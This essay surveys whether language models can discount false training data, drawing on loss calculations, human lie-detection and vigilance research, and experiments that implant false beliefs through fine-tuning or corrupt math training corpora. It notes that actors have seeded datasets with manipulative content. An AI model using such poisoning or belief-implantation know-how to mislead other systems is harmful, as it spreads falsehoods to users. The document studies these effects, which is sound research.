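# Can language models tell which of their training data is false?

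## What does it mean to discount false training data?

Large language models produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. They learn to do this from enormous collections of writing, much of it copied from the internet. These collections mix accurate reports with mistakes, lies, novels and outdated news. A person who reads a tabloid, a novel and a physics textbook in the same week can remember all of them and still trust their claims to very different degrees. Similarly, a language model discounts a text when it learns that the text exists and what it contains, without coming to treat its claims as true.

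### How a model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. This computation uses a very large number of adjustable values called weights, which hold whatever the model retains from its training. In each of many training steps, the model predicts the next token of a real document. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly so that this token would get a higher probability next time.

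In pretraining, the first and largest phase, developers run this procedure over a huge general collection of text, or corpus, to produce a base model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use fine-tuning and other methods, together called post-training, to turn a base model into an assistant that answers questions.

The corrections aim to reduce the loss, which for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero when the model gave that token a high probability, and large when the model rated it nearly impossible. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the usual pretraining objective as the average of −log p(x) over texts x from the corpus, where p(x) is the model's probability for the whole text. The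 formula has no term for whether the text is true.

Suppose that a bridge opened in 1931, and that of ten articles mentioning the date, seven give 1931 and three give 1934. If the year is one token and the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, a model that assigns 70 per cent to 1931 and 30 per cent to 1934 has an average loss of 0.61 on the year. A model that has learned the correct date, and assigns 99 per cent to 1931 and 1 per cent to 1934, has an average loss of 1.39, because each wrong article now adds much more to the loss. Further training on these articles would push the second model back towards 70 and 30. The loss would be the same whether the wrong dates were lies, typing errors or fiction.

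The calculation changes if something in the articles indicates which year is coming. If all three wrong articles come from one tabloid, the model can lower its loss by learning to expect 1934 after the tabloid's name and 1931 elsewhere. Prediction can therefore reward learning which source prints which year, but neither year is marked as correct. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) starts from the puzzle that models appear to "know" what is true although their training data has no truth labels.

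*TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of test questions that invite popular misconceptions, attributed the poor scores of the models of its day to their training. They had learned to predict human text, so they were likely to repeat false claims that people often make, such as that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, makes the more general point that mimicking text is a different goal from modelling the world accurately. Both works predate current systems. Kalai and colleagues consider it obvious that base models may copy errors from their training data ("garbage in, garbage out"), but they also note that post-training reduces some of this copying, including that of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

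A model can also invent falsehoods that were not in its training data, and better discounting would not prevent these. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will still make some errors even if its corpus is error-free and it fits that corpus well. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear there only once, the researchers expect the base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

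### Four kinds of untrue text

An honest error is a false statement by someone who meant to get it right. Many such errors are scattered, so other texts on the same subject outnumber and contradict them. Popular misconceptions are the exception, because thousands of sincere people make the same mistake in the same words.

Outdated claims were true when written. If a page from 2015 correctly names a country's prime minister, a careful reader needs only the date to interpret it. A model trained on thousands of such pages may still give the old name when asked who is prime minister now. *Truthful AI* (2021) describes a broader form of this failure in GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, which sometimes gave answers that were true in a context common in its training data but false in the context of the question.

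Fiction is untrue without being a mistake or a deceit, and writers rarely hide that they are making it up. Models do discount some of it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the probability the models gave to "real" for 24 real entities and 24 fictional ones. The fictional set included Hogwarts and the Tyrell Corporation, which a model has read a good deal about, and the ordinary model the researchers started from could tell these from real places and firms. It had learned what the stories contain without treating Hogwarts as a real school. The test also used names the researchers had made up, such as "orrenite". Success on those is weaker evidence, because a model could call a name fictional merely because it is unfamiliar. Hogwarts is also an easy case, because many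 reviews and encyclopaedia entries call it fiction.

Deliberate deception is harder to detect than honest error because a deceiver manipulates the cues that readers use to judge a text, such as who wrote it, how it is written, what it cites and whether other texts agree. A deceiver can borrow the name of a respected institution, adopt the style of a technical report, invent the studies in the footnotes and, with enough effort, publish other texts that agree. If a model learns to trust writing with certain features, a deceiver can imitate those features. Some deceivers target models as well as people. Tech Policy Press' *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, a commentary, reports that Russian actors have deliberately seeded major datasets with manipulative content.

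### Recognising, reading and training

To discount false training data, a model has to recognise that a text is unreliable and use that recognition both when reading the text and when training on it. Reading here means processing a document placed in the prompt, the input to which the model responds. Training on a document changes the model's weights, while reading it does not. Recognising unreliable text and using that recognition while reading are close to what psychologists call epistemic vigilance, the ability to judge testimony by who gives it, why, and whether it fits what is known. Human readers have no clear counterpart to the split between reading and training, because for them reading also produces the lasting change.

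A model may be able to recognise and discount a false story in its prompt but fail to discount the same story in its training data, as in this invented example. The *Harrow Vale Gazette* prints a story that the town council has banned bicycles, under the line "April Fools' edition: every story on this page is made up". A user pastes the page into a prompt and asks whether it is reliable, and the model answers that it is a joke. With the page still in the prompt, the user asks whether it is legal to cycle in Harrow Vale. The model answers that it has no reason to think cycling is illegal, since the ban is part of the joke. A developer then fine-tunes the same model on several hundred rewritten versions of the story, each with the April Fools' line at the top. When someone later asks, with no article in the prompt, whether it is legal to cycle in Harrow Vale, the model replies that the council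 has banned it.

The way training works does not rule this out. When the model reads an article in its input, it computes its answer from the April Fools' line, the story and the question together. After training, the articles are gone and only their effect on the weights remains. At least two changes to the weights could have lowered the loss on those articles. The narrow one makes the model expect a story about a bicycle ban after an April Fools' line from this newspaper. The broad one makes it link Harrow Vale and bicycles with a ban wherever they come up. Discounting means making the narrow change, but the articles alone do not favour it over the broad one.

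*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that models easily recognised documents with a clear disclaimer as false when asked about them, but began to assert the more plausible false claims after training on those same documents.

Models can use a text differently when they read it in a prompt than when they train on it, even if the text is true. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) built controlled datasets, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested what the models could infer. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, although in some cases fine-tuning did better than earlier work had suggested. If a model often fails to draw the consequences of a true statement it trained on, it is less surprising that a disclaimer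 loses its effect when the model trains on it. A model's success at judging documents in a prompt is also weak evidence of how training on those documents would affect it.

### What "belief" means for a model

Researchers need a working definition of belief to say whether a model has come to treat a claim as true. Most researchers who study false training data define belief by behaviour, as Sutradhar and Roger do explicitly. Under this definition, a model believes a claim if it answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true.

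*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that not every state that represents the world is a belief, and that the standard for belief is truth, so a false belief is defective. This matters particularly for language models, because a state that encodes "texts of this sort go on to mention a bicycle ban" can be a perfect prediction whether or not there is a ban. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, which means that the model's outputs depend on the representation.

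The behavioural definition lets researchers proceed without settling whether models have beliefs in a stricter sense. It also fits the practical worry, since a user who gets a wrong answer about the traffic rules is no better off if the model didn't believe it in that sense. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, a 2021 paper on detecting and updating model beliefs, argues that many stricter definitions would exclude beliefs that real people hold.

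We can test whether "belief" is a useful description of how a language model behaves. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models it could, with a ranking accuracy between 0.8 and 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Weaker models scored much lower. This is decent evidence that "belief" fairly summarizes how strong models act on yes-or-no questions about material they are given. The study did not examine claims that models had learned from false training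 data, where the evidence is more mixed.

A model can repeat a claim it has only memorized, so Slocum and colleagues test whether it uses the claim in other tasks, maintains it when challenged, and shows internal activity similar to its activity on true statements. For example, a model that believes the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes software for an oven, and should maintain the claim when a second model argues against it. These tests do not always agree. One model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but then correctly identified it as the error when asked to critique a text. The Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* concludes that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs.

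A belief rate, the share of test answers that agree with a given claim, can't be interpreted without knowing how the test counts answers. Slocum and colleagues count answers that fit the false claim better than the true one and leave out ambiguous answers. Sutradhar and Roger, who put false claims in the prompt, count an answer only if it acts on the claim and never names the prompt as its source. An ordinary model scores close to zero under this rule, even when it goes along with the claim, because it almost always mentions where the claim came from. Mentioning the source is a modest form of discounting, but a looser measure would have counted these answers as belief.

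Forgetting is the wrong goal, because a model with no trace of the knuckle-cracking story could not tell a worried user where the idea comes from or what is wrong with it. A model that had never seen a fraudulent email would be little help in spotting one. In the Harrow Vale case, a model that discounts well can still report, with no article in the prompt, that the *Gazette* once ran an April Fools' story about a bicycle ban. When asked whether cycling is legal there, the model gives the same answer it would have given before the training.

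## What abilities does judging testimony require?

A reader who discounts the *Harrow Vale Gazette*'s story about bicycles must first judge that the story is unreliable. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything we learn because someone tells us. A language model learns almost everything this way in pretraining, and it can't go to Harrow Vale to check the story.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people could not rely on testimony as heavily as they do without mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. We might do well simply to trust other people's competence, since they are mistaken about as often as we are and know things we don't. But their interests rarely match ours exactly, and they sometimes gain by misleading us. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not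 to collide, but they also watch where others are heading, mostly without noticing that they do, and watch more closely when someone behaves oddly.

### Whom to believe and what to believe

Vigilance towards the source means judging whom to believe. A reliable source is competent, meaning that it has genuine information on the subject, and benevolent, meaning that it intends to share that information with this audience. Both can change with the topic and the occasion. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is usually reliable about Japanese prints, but her claims deserve more caution when she wants to sell a print of her own. Making such distinctions takes mental effort, so people often rely on a general impression instead. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated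 at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People evidently form these impressions quickly, but the correlation is not evidence that the impressions are accurate.

Vigilance towards the content means judging whether a claim is believable, whoever makes it. A few statements refute themselves, such as "I am mute" spoken aloud. For most others, the hearer must check whether the claim fits what they already believe. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is only 22. Since medical training takes many years, you must either stop believing he is a doctor or trust Lucy a little less. Sperber and colleagues think this check takes little effort, because understanding a statement already brings the relevant background knowledge to mind. But the check is only as reliable as that knowledge, so someone who is sure that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will find the correction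 suspicious.

A vigilant reader also needs to remember where a claim came from, notice when several reports share one origin, and work out what a speaker knows and wants. Researchers have tested language models for some of these abilities by putting documents in the prompt. A short calculation shows how much each ability matters.

### What a report is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 1 per cent chance of being true before seeing any report (its prior probability). A newspaper prints 90 per cent of true claims of this kind and 10 per cent of false ones. Out of 10,000 such claims, it prints 90 of the 100 true ones and 990 of the 9,900 false ones. So only 90 of the 1,080 printed claims, or 8.3 per cent, are true. The report makes the claim about eight times as likely, but the claim is still probably false.

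Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

The odds before any reports are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds after one report are 9 to 99.

Now two more newspapers print the claim. If each investigated it independently and is as reliable as the first, each report multiplies the odds by 9 again. If they copied the first newspaper, they would have printed the claim whether it was true or false, so their reports don't change the odds.

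| What the reader has seen | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No report | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One report | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| One report and two copies of it, recognised as copies | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| Three independent reports | 729 to 99 | 88% |
| A report from a source that makes the claim whether or not it is true | 1 to 99 | 1% |

A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports therefore goes from thinking the claim very unlikely to being fairly sure of it, although the evidence is the same. Partial copying also weakens the evidence. If a second newspaper copies the first newspaper half the time and investigates for itself the other half, the two reports together have a likelihood ratio of about 15.5 and raise the claim's probability to 14 per cent. Two fully independent reports would raise it to 45 per cent.

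Source memory is the ability to remember where a claim came from. Without it, a reader can't correct these mistakes later. If the reader learns a month afterwards that the first newspaper prints anything it receives, they can go back to 1 per cent as long as they remember that this newspaper was the only basis for the claim. A reader who remembers only that the claim is "somewhat likely" can't undo the change, and can't tell whether the story is new evidence or the old report when they see it again.

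Readers are usually unsure how reliable a source is, so they have to judge the source and the claim together. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent confident that the newspaper is as reliable as described above, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it prints every sensational claim it hears. After reading the report, the reader should consider the claim 4.6 per cent likely instead of 8.3. The probability that the newspaper prints every sensational claim should rise from 10 to 51 per cent, because an implausible claim is evidence that its source is unreliable, just as Gil's supposed age may be evidence that Lucy is.

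The last row of the table shows why motives matter. An advertiser will call a product excellent whether or not it is, so the praise is no evidence that it is good. To recognize this, the reader has to ask what the advertiser would have said if the product were bad.

### Misleading with true statements

A speaker can also mislead without saying anything false. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. They built a Bayesian model of two kinds of listener. The credulous listener assumes that speakers choose their words to inform, while the vigilant listener allows that they may be choosing them to persuade.

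The credulous listener learned quickly from cooperative speakers, but a persuasive speaker could easily mislead it. The vigilant listener inferred the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade, but it needed more evidence. Its advantage came from considering what else the speaker could have said. If most of the patients had improved, an investigator who wanted to promote the drug would have said "most", so "some" suggests that the results were disappointing.

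This result applies to idealised listeners and doesn't measure how often people reason this way. It shows that even perfect vigilance slows learning when a listener is surrounded by honest, helpful speakers.

### How well people detect lies

People are poor at telling whether a stranger is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical study, 41 people each judged one message, about 52 seconds long, from each of 16 speakers. Usually half of the messages were lies, so guessing would give 50 per cent correct. On average, people judged 54 per cent of the messages correctly, and no group of judges did better than 73 per cent.

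The judges correctly classified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they called about 57 per cent of all messages true. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias. A judge's verdict that a stranger is honest has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, compared with 9 in the newspaper example.

Truth bias is separate from accuracy. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, describes vigilance using two quantities from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well someone tells sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is their threshold for trusting a claim. In Bond and DePaulo's data, differences between studies came mainly from the criterion. Groups that caught more lies also wrongly accused more honest speakers. The paper *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports that earlier large-scale replications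 linked a trusting disposition to more truth bias but found no link with accuracy. Making people more suspicious would therefore mostly change which mistakes they make.

The low accuracy may be because people look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs away. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations in four meta-analyses and found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). Some evidence suggests that people are mistaken about what to look for. In *I Told You So!*, a replication study of beliefs about verbal signs of lying, participants correctly identified only 2 of 10 signs that do separate lies from truths, though participants in the original study had identified 6. But knowing the right signs would not help much if liars show few of them. Sperber and colleagues conclude from their survey of the research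 that liars keep the outward signs to a minimum. Even trained people have trouble spotting these signs, including in three-year-olds.

A speaker's manner can also mislead. People believe liars who seem credible more often than truth-tellers who don't, according to *Lie defectives*, a Science News report on a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo.

These experiments measure only a narrow part of vigilance. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the speaker and the judge already knew each other, and the judges made their decisions on the spot, without aids. The judges had no record of the speaker's past statements and no chance to ask anyone else. The 54 per cent figure is good evidence that demeanour is a weak cue, but little evidence of how well people judge testimony when they know the source and have time to check.

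Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, proposes that people passively believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Most communication is honest, so this habit is efficient and usually gives the right answer, though people are occasionally deceived. A rough calculation supports him. If nine out of ten statements are honest, someone who believes everything is right 90 per cent of the time, while someone who judges each statement with the accuracy of Bond and DePaulo's participants is right only about 60 per cent of the time. Experiments in which half the statements are lies therefore make a sensible habit look like a bias. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, examines this use of equal numbers of truths and lies.

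Street (2015), in *ALIED*, disagrees that people start from belief and presents them as adaptive lie detectors. Levine and Street, comparing their theories in *Lie–truth judgments*, explain that on this view people use Bayesian reasoning on whatever information is available. A person with no useful clue about a speaker could then guess "true" because most statements are true. This theory and the theory that people start from belief make many of the same predictions about behaviour, so a high rate of "true" answers can't show which is right.

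Sperber and colleagues dispute the idea of default trust for another reason. They argue that people could hardly notice grounds for suspicion unless they were already watching for them. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013), Sperber adds that hearers' vigilance is a large part of why most speakers are honest. If so, where nobody checks what speakers say, they may not be honest often enough for trust to be worthwhile.

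In a 2022 paper on truth-default theory, Levine lists message repetition among the factors that affect whether people accept false political claims. If repetition makes a claim more believable, people are making the same mistake with copied reports as in the newspaper example.

### Do people believe a claim before they reject it?

Levine's theory is about what people do when nothing makes them suspicious. A stronger claim is that people briefly believe a false statement even when told it is false. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, traced this idea to the philosopher Spinoza. They compared the mind to a library that labels only its fiction, so any book without a label looks like non-fiction, including a novel that hasn't been labelled yet. If the mind works like this, interrupting people while they process a statement should make them mistake false statements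 for true ones, but not the reverse.

Gilbert and colleagues tested this with 35 students, who read 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The statements contained invented words that the students believed were Hopi. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials a tone then sounded, and the students had to press a button at once. Later they had to say which statements had been true.

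Interruption made little difference to the true statements, which the students identified correctly 58 per cent of the time with the tone and 55 per cent without it. For false statements, interruption lowered the figure from 55 per cent to 35 per cent. Students remembered 33 per cent of the interrupted false statements as true, compared with 21 per cent of the uninterrupted ones. A habit of guessing "true" doesn't explain this, because the students answered "false" more often than "true" about statements they had never seen. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so these percentages are based on few answers.

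Of these findings, this result comes closest to testing source memory. The students rarely mistook the false statements for new ones, whether or not the tone had sounded. They remembered the statements but not that they had been labeled false. Even without interruption, they remembered about a fifth of the false statements as true by the end of the session.

In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone also found effects on decisions. They gave people a crime report containing statements marked as false, and asked them to recommend a prison sentence. According to *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an online essay about the experiments, some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a moving row of numbers. They recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when the statements made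 it look worse. The other participants, who could concentrate, recommended averages of 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively.

Later experiments found that the effect depends on the statement. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) pointed out that you learn nothing about what a twyrin is from "a twyrin is not a doctor". They showed 20 students photographs of people with statements about them. Some statements were informative when false. For example, if you learn that someone does not own a television, you can guess something about that person. Others were not, such as the statement that someone drinks tea for breakfast. Interruption made students misremember false statements as true when the falsehood was uninformative, but had no effect on their memory when it was informative.

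In a second experiment, Hasson and colleagues measured how quickly 16 students recognised a word that a statement implied, such as "optimist" after a statement that someone expects things to turn out well. Students were faster when they knew the statement was true than when they did not yet know whether it was true. If people automatically believed whatever they understood, the two times should have been the same.

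The conference poster *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. Participants mistook more false statements for true than true statements for false when the statements were plausible, and did the opposite when they were implausible. Kubsch cites similar evidence from other reading research that readers slow down at claims that contradict what they know, even when their task is to ignore the contradiction.

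The later experiments, though small, count against the belief-first view, which holds that readers automatically believe a claim as part of understanding it. They fit better with the idea that readers easily forget a bare label of "false", especially when the claim is plausible and the label gives them nothing to believe in its place. Some philosophers still defend the belief-first view, and *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* cites both of Gilbert's papers in discussing it.

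### Does detecting deception require a theory of mind?

Sperber and colleagues hold that vigilance against deception requires a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and want. In their account, the hearer has to represent something like "she believes this is false, but wants me to believe it". On the opposing view, a learned record of the speaker's reliability is enough, because the hearer only has to notice that what the speaker says often turns out to be false.

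Part of the disagreement is about what counts as detecting deception. A hearer needs some idea of the speaker's intent to recognise a statement as a lie, since only intent separates a lie from an honest mistake, but can refuse to rely on a false statement without considering intent. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on the alarm calls of an individual that has raised a series of false alarms. Sperber and colleagues think the monkeys may simply treat those calls as noise, which would still protect them from the next false alarm.

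Young children also show some selective trust before they understand lying. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports experiments in which three-year-olds already preferred the word of a kind speaker to that of a mean one. Children did not understand that what a liar says is false until about four. Around the same age, they began to recognise a lie when told that the speaker meant to deceive them, and they got better at this over the next two years.

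Children also use past accuracy to decide whom to trust. In two experiments summarised on PhilArchive, an index of philosophy papers, children heard one informant make accurate statements and another make inaccurate ones. Most four-year-olds expected the difference to continue and trusted the accurate informant, unless that informant contradicted what they had seen. Three-year-olds were less selective. Tracking accuracy and preferring kind people evidently give children some protection even if they don't fully understand deceit, although the large improvement at four fits Sperber and colleagues' view that understanding minds also helps protect them.

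A record works best against habitual liars. A few prolific liars are responsible for most deception, according to the description of Levine's book *Duped* by the bookseller Labyrinth Books, so remembering who they are should prevent much of it. A record also protects against honest but incompetent sources, whom looking for a motive would not expose. A language model could acquire such a record if it learned during training which tagged sources to trust.

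A single lie from a reliable source is much harder to detect. Suppose Joan has been right about Japanese prints 99 times out of 100, and now tells you the print she is selling is genuine. If she would say so whether or not it was, her statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence that the print is genuine, however good her record. A hearer who considers what she stands to gain can ignore this statement and still trust her about prints in museums. But if the hearer tracks only her overall record, he will believe her even if she is lying, and after discovering the lie he will lower her score only slightly and believe her again at the next sale.

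The defender of records can reply that the hearer should keep a more detailed record. Someone who has dealt with many sellers may have learned that they exaggerate, and can apply this to Joan without thinking about her intentions. This works in familiar situations, but it fails when the motive is new, because there are no past cases to learn from. It also fails against a deceiver who tells the truth for years in order to be believed once, since that deceiver is relying on the hearer to trust a good record.

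Selective truth is also difficult to detect with simple records. The drug company's investigator may never have made a false statement, so her accuracy record would be perfect. A hearer could instead track how drugs performed after similar reports, but that requires many past cases with known outcomes. Fang and colleagues' vigilant listener needs only an idea of what the investigator wants and what else she could have said.

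Thinking about motives can also mislead. In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024) linked poor lie detection to using statistical cues too little and relying too much on one's own behaviour. An honest person who asks "would I lie here?" may get the wrong answer about someone else. If Joan lies for a reason nobody could guess, neither her record nor her apparent motives will reveal the lie. The buyer would have to examine the print or ask an expert who hasn't just taken Joan's word for it.

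## When does learning to predict text favour the true answer?

Suppose that 100 documents give the opening year of the bridge in the earlier example, 70 of them correctly and 30 with the same wrong year. As before, a model that can't tell the two groups apart predicts best by giving the right year a probability of 0.7 and the wrong year 0.3. With logarithms to base 2, which measure the loss in bits, its average loss on the year is

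−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits.

A source cue, meaning any feature of a text that indicates who produced it or how reliable it is, can lower this loss. If one tabloid published all 30 wrong documents and none of the right ones, a model that learns this can predict the year in every document and eliminate the whole loss of 0.88 bits per document. If the tabloid instead published 24 of the wrong documents and six of the right ones, the cue is weaker and reduces the loss by about 0.37 bits per document. In both cases, the cue helps the model predict which year a document will give, but doesn't show which year is right.

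If instead only 30 documents have the right year and the other 70 all give the same wrong one, the best prediction gives the wrong year a probability of 0.7, and a model that always answers with the most probable year will always be wrong. This depends on the wrong documents agreeing. If the 70 errors are spread evenly over 14 different years, each wrong year gets a probability of 0.05, and the right year is by far the most probable at 0.3.

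Real models learn patterns as well as how often each answer appears, and true answers may follow patterns that mistakes don't. In algebra, one set of rules produces every correct answer, while a careless slip can produce almost anything. Training might therefore favour the correct answer even when wrong answers are just as common.

### An experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

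*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training models with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on mathematics problems. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice with worked steps, once solved correctly and once with an error.

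In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. For example, a solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version, the errors were coherent, meaning they always followed the same false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem, and calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

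share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all the wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution half of the probability, however many wrong solutions split the other half. If the correct solution gets more than half, the model favours it.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against coherent errors | Coherent errors, solutions of equal length only |
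| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer had a nine-point advantage over random errors. Krestnikov got almost the same result, 59.4 per cent, on a second corpus in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution. On that corpus, the advantage already appeared at 12 million parameters.

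Small models put some probability on wrong answers that never occurred in their training data. This lowers their shares, so a low share doesn't mean that a small model favoured random errors. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training models on a related corpus with no false rule, where a perfect model would score 100 per cent. The largest scored 99.7 per cent and the smallest 64.1. A small preference for the correct answer could therefore go unnoticed in the smaller models.

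The correct answer had no advantage over coherent errors at any size. The shares are slightly below 50 per cent mainly because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get a higher probability. The shares come closer to 50 per cent when the solutions are the same length.

### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the effect

Earlier research on contradictory data usually measured pair accuracy, which is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to a single wrong one. The 86-million-parameter models had a pair accuracy of 87.4 per cent when the wrong answer was a random error.

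Comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time overstates how much a model favours the truth when an error can take many forms. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 0.05, so the correct answer wins every comparison, although the wrong answers together are just as likely. In Krestnikov's data, pair accuracy was 37.4 points above chance, but the correct answer's share of the probability was only 9 points above chance.

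Dividing the probability among many errors does affect what users see, because they often get only the model's most probable answer. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent of the problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5 per cent. Some of this gap may arise because probability was split among the random errors, as it was among the 14 wrong years in the bridge example.

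The exaggeration misled Krestnikov too. The first version of the paper used compression to explain the models' preference. A program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. A model has to memorise random errors one by one, but it can store a coherent set of errors as a single rule. Krestnikov therefore expected training to favour the truth more strongly as the false alternative took longer to describe.

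One test of this idea gave the smallest models several false rules, with one picked at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47 to 79 per cent, which the paper's first version presented as its main evidence. But the correct answer's share of the probability, measured later on the same models, was 47.9 per cent with one rule and 47.8 with two. Pair accuracy had risen only because the second rule split the errors' probability between two answers.

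In another test, a single false rule added an offset to a product, using a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 offsets. A longer table takes more bits to describe, so the share should have risen with the table's length. At 86 million parameters, it was 55.6 per cent with 1 offset, 51.9 with 4, 52.6 with 16 and 51.3 with 64. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference grows with the length of the false description. He has also withdrawn the claims that models favour coherent errors over the truth and that the preference for truth exists at every model size.

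The 55.6 per cent in this test is an exception to the main result. With only one offset, the rule always added the same amount to the first product. An offset of 3, for example, would give 6 × 7 = 45 and 8 × 5 = 43. Although this is a single, consistent false rule, the correct answer had an advantage at every model size, with a share of about 63 per cent at both 3.5 million and 12 million parameters. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct, which may matter, but Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements.

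### When a model can predict the error

In a further experiment, Krestnikov varied how predictable the errors were and tested larger models on problems they had not seen. In most versions, he compared the correct answer to each problem with about 17 possible wrong answers, and this set stayed the same across those versions. The versions differed in how one of these wrong answers was chosen for the training data. In one, the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add, a pattern that a model can learn.

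| How the training data selected the wrong answer | Share at 474 million parameters | Share at 3.08 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By one digit in the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| No wrong answers in the data | 97.2% | 99.0% |

When one digit determined the error, the correct answer's share fell below 50 per cent. When the error depended on two digits, a pattern that is harder to learn, the share was close to 50 per cent.

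At 474 million parameters, the models still favoured the correct answer over the predictable error. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the digit selected, the correct one had 65.1 per cent of the probability. Its overall share was low because the models also gave probability to other wrong answers. They may have been less confident in arithmetic generally, since the corpora with random and predictable errors did not contain the same problems. The result is good evidence that the advantage of the truth depends on how predictable the errors are, but weak evidence that training can favour a predictable falsehood over the truth.

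### Why propaganda is harder to filter out than mistakes

Typing errors and independent slips of memory resemble Krestnikov's random errors, while propaganda and myths are more like his coherent ones. A campaign that blames every shortage on the same foreign enemy produces false claims that a model can predict from the topic alone. Deceivers who coordinate their stories also avoid the disagreements that weaken random errors. The mechanism that gives the truth a modest advantage over honest mistakes may therefore not help it against well-organised lies.

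When errors are coherent, models tend to favour whichever answer is more common in training. In a version of the experiment with 3.5-million-parameter models, 70 per cent of the training solutions followed the false rule, as in the reversed bridge example, and the models favoured the false answer in 85.3 per cent of pairs. With 60 per cent false solutions, they still favoured it in 72.2 per cent. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because a coherent rule produces only one wrong answer per problem. These models learned everything from the mixed corpus, so the figures don't show how many false documents it takes to change a model that already knows the subject.

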